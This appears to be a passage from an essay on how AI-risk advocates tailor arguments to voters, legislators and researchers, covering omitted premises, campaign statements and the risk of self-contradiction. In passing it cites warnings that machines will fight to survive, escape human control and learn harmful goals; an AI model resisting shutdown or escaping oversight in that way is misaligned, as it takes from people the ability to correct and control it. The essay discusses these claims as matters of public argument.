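A speaker can do better on most of these tests by leaving premises out. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. It might, but a voter worried about jobs could be satisfied by retraining schemes or unemployment pay, neither of which limits what AI developers build. If a company then promised a superintelligence that created jobs, that voter would have no reason to object, because they had accepted a conclusion near the speaker's own without being persuaded of P3 to P5.

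Campaigners sometimes openly choose to leave out detail. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* asks AI safety experts to sign a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, and explains that it omits the nuances of their views so that the general public can understand it. This is reasonable if the public mainly needs to know that many experts are worried, but it leaves readers with the same weakness as the politicians who relied on a list of names. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign page from 2026, combines a call for a global slowdown with questions about scams, deepfakes and artists who compete with copies of themselves. Someone could sign because of any of these concerns without having a view on whether AI will escape human control.

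Speakers who tailor their message also risk contradicting themselves. Someone might tell AI ethics researchers that software has no will of its own and that companies are to blame for what it does, then warn a parliament that machines will fight to survive. Someone else might tell a reviewer that AGI "could" learn harmful goals, then tell voters that it will. An opponent could easily quote the two statements together, giving listeners who already suspect the speaker's motives, as Ted Cruz and David Sacks do, better grounds for their suspicion.

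New audiences also judge people by old statements. According to thezvi, critics have spent years using the 2023 pause letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted to halt development then, though most had not.

Speakers can choose different premises for different readers without contradicting themselves. The reviewer, the philosopher and the legislator each received a different argument about shutdown, but someone could believe all three. Speakers can stay consistent by publishing a full version with every premise and their honest probability for each, then checking each shorter version against it. A speaker who puts P3 at 40 percent in the full version can tell a legislator that the danger is serious enough to act on, but not that disaster is certain.
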